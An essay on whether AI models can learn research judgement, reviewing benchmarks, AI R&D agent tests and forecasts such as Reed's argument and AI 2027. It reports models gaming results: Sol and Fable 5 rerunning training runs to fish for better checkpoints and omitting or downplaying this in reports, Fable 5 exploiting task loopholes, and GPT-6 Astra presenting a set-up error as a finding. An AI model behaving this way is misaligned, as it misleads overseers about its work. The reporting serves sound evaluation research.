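TastyBench tried to measure models' judgement against citations. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how fast they gathered citations over their first 15 months. It then described the main ideas of two papers at a time to a model and asked it to choose between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking. Longer summaries of the methods did not help much, but when Gemini read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking.

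The test had no human baseline, and its creators accept that this is a serious weakness. Experts might have done just as badly, since a paper can gather citations for coming out first or for coming from a famous laboratory. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether models' judgement is worse than people's.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used a better proxy and did include experts. The task was to predict which of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training, had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained a model on 6,000 such pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, all from after the underlying model's training data ended. On ideas about language processing, the model was right 64.4% of the time and beat human experts by a large margin.

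That figure can be put into the terms of the selection example. If values and errors both follow bell curves, a judge whose error is *s* picks the better of two random options with probability

½ + arcsin(1/√(1 + *s*²)) / π

An error of 1 gives 75%, and an error of 2 gives 64.8%, so the trained model is about as good as the proxy in the bottom row of the table. Using it to choose from a thousand ideas would be much better than choosing at random, but would gain less than half of what a perfect judge could.

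*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that much smaller models can learn the same skill. It counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea when the pair was shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Before training, one small model scored 25.3% and another 30.0%. Training raised their scores, including on a separate set of questions that other people had put together differently.

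These results favour the view that judgement can be recovered from experiments. The models learned from records of what had worked, with no expert explaining why, and at least one of them outperformed the experts. But the pairs of ideas in the 2025 study's main test came from conference papers, so researchers had already thought them worth trying. The study also tested its model on unpublished ideas, including some generated by an AI agent. In both cases, the task was to predict which of two methods would score higher on a benchmark. Deciding which problems are worth working on is a different skill, and benchmark results cannot settle that question.

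### Agents with a research budget

Predicting results is also easier than producing them. Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently found (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen the human technique.

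That technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model one score for each attempt, which doesn't show where the attempt went wrong. But a failed program often also produces an error message. SDPO uses such messages to give the model much more detailed feedback than a single score, without needing a stronger model as a teacher.

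On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and Sol apparently copied existing methods. When Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best, so random variation made a useless method look better. This is a small example of the selection problem, since the best of 20 identical runs will look about 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one. The models' working notes show that they knew this. Fable 5 wrote that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

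The test had a clear measure of success, so the models did not fail for lack of one. They ran short of good ideas and then exploited noise in the measure. Newer models that had probably read the SDPO paper in training did better, but still not as well as the original. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. Carrying out an idea evidently also takes judgement, for instance about whether a bad result comes from a bad idea or a faulty experiment.

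One technique is a small sample, and the test was harsh because Epoch chose a method that had succeeded. No human researchers worked under the same conditions, and most would probably not have invented SDPO in 3,000 GPU-hours either.

Kirgis and colleagues chose questions with no single score to improve. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on these questions, and they reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

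The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. It started in sensible directions, close to the authors' own. Then it tested its ideas on small data sets it had made up or picked by hand, and presented weak negative results as findings. In both runs it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and it finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

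The agent had also been getting advice from AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. They raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised, but the agent responded mostly by adding caveats. So a model could at least partly detect that the work was poor, but this did not lead to better work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

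The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. There were also only two projects. But a score of 1 or 2 out of 6 is low even after allowing for a lot of bias, and both reviewers were confident. The comparison is less fair on time, since the people had months and the agent had six days, although the agent did not use all six.

### Models marking their own work

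An automated laboratory would need models to judge results as well as produce them. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, using criteria its staff would also have to meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. The models could suggest promising research directions but were less able to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

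In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first. There is no rule for telling whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake, and people seem to learn the difference by misjudging such results and having someone catch the error.

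Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a large difference that doesn't show up in Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, where the two are about equal.

On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Earlier, *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* found the same bias in GPT-4 and two weaker models, which recognized and favored their own summaries of articles.

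A model's bias toward its own work does more damage than ordinary noise, because it skews every grade in the same direction and repeated grading by the same model won't remove it. If a laboratory trained its next model to get high grades from the current one, the new model could learn the old one's preferences along with its skills. Comparing the model's choices with people's choices or with later results would reveal the bias, but that requires returning to a slower and more expensive measure.

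### Reed's argument

Because of this problem, Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects an automated AI laboratory to get better and better at its own tests while its skill outside the laboratory falls behind. He thinks AI research may well be automated, but he disagrees with the many people who expect a data centre full of AI researchers to soon produce systems that are better than people at everything.

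He argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. The internet is full of writing about how to negotiate or run a business, but it has few step-by-step records of anyone doing these things. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess. Programming is the main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

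He says that learning more from each example would not help where there are no examples, and that simulation would not help because the AI researchers could not tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job was right. Even in programming, he notes, maintainers of real software would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic tests of the SWE-bench benchmark. Some information, such as which products customers will choose, does not exist until people act, so he concludes that AI has to work in the economy to learn.

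Reed warns readers that the essay is bombastic, and parts of it are guesses. He has not shown that skill in one field fails to carry over to others. He mainly argues that if it did carry over, AI companies would have shown stronger evidence by now. A reader replied that generalisation can improve suddenly after long training, and that companies could get cheap data from industries where AI is easy to introduce. Reed partly allows for the second point, since he expects AI to learn as it spreads. GPT-6.2's protein designs also count somewhat against his view, because a general-purpose model did work previously done by specialised programs, although most of its small proteins failed in the laboratory.

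AI's advances in mathematics, where a proof checker gives a perfect measure of success, fit his view and the opposing view equally well, because both sides expect rapid progress where success is easy to check.

### The case that judgement will grow with experiments

The opposing view is that a model can learn judgement from results, as it learns other things. An automated laboratory would run far more experiments than any person could follow, and every copy of a model could learn from all of them. Short-run results in AI research are fairly good proxies, because researchers can find out within hours whether a training method improves a model. In Sourbut's terms, the stock of judgement would grow faster than it wears out. AI researchers with better judgement could then design systems that learn other jobs from less practice.

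The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, relies on something like this. *AI 2027* argued that an automated laboratory would soon be limited by computing power unless it became better at choosing experiments, so the group had to forecast how far that skill would rise above the human range. In November 2026 the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* moved its forecasts much earlier. All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

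Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. That is relevant, but research can speed up without the models' judgement improving, if people choose the experiments and AI carries them out faster. This is still the usual arrangement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) notes that AI systems propose and test ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

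Models have also improved at research tasks with a clear score. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, models tried to cut the time needed to train a network to recognise small pictures with 94% accuracy. Fable 5 beat the best existing solution, while older models made only shallow changes. Fable 5 was also best at exploiting loopholes in the task, and Reed would expect both results. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a similar contest and found that models differed widely in which experiments they chose and how they read noisy results. These differences suggest that such judgement can presumably improve, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

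A model that improves between versions has not necessarily learned from its own experience. Epoch AI tested whether models learn this way by having them repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that there was little evidence that they did. Several new models have come out since then, but if the finding still holds, more experiments will improve models' judgement only when developers train the results into the next model. That would make improvement slower but would not stop it.

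Reed and the AI Futures Project disagree less about 2027 than the titles of their works suggest. Reed's argument is consistent with AI becoming excellent at AI research, where code and test scores are plentiful. He would object to the second forecast, that AI will then beat experts at nearly everything within months.

### Evidence that would separate them

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, traced disagreements about automated research to different assumptions and looked for new evidence that could test them. Another high benchmark score would not test these assumptions, because both sides expect it.

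A direct test of judgement would collect 200 research proposals in a field where a small trial takes a few days. A model, a group of experts and a random draw would each choose 20, and the organisers would run all 200, so that rejected proposals were tested too. If the proposals' quality had a standard deviation of 1, a perfect judge's choices would average about 1.7 above the mean. The choices of a judge with an error of 2, like the trained model, would average about 0.8 above it, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4, so a single round could be enough to distinguish judgement from luck.

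The organisers could then train copies of the model on the results of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 earlier experiments and repeat the test with each copy. The test should include proposals from the same field as the experiments, from a neighbouring field, and from the same field a year later. If scores rose with the number of experiments on all three sets of proposals, the model's judgement would be improving in the way the forecasters need. If they rose only on the first, Reed would be right that the laboratory was learning to do well on its own test. Any drop in scores after a year would also be the first measurement of how fast judgement goes out of date.

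Small trials are still a proxy, so after two years the organisers should check which of the successful ideas other laboratories have adopted and found to work on problems that nobody had used for testing. The most useful result would be the gap between the short-run score and this later one. If Reed is right, the gap will widen as models get stronger and optimise more heavily for the short-run score. If it stayed the same or narrowed, higher short-run scores would mean better research outside the laboratory.

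For jobs outside research, the test would need a model that had improved only inside a data centre to run something like a shop or a repair business. Comparing its profit in the first month with that of an older model with a year's experience in the same trade would show how much its improvement in the data centre had replaced practice.
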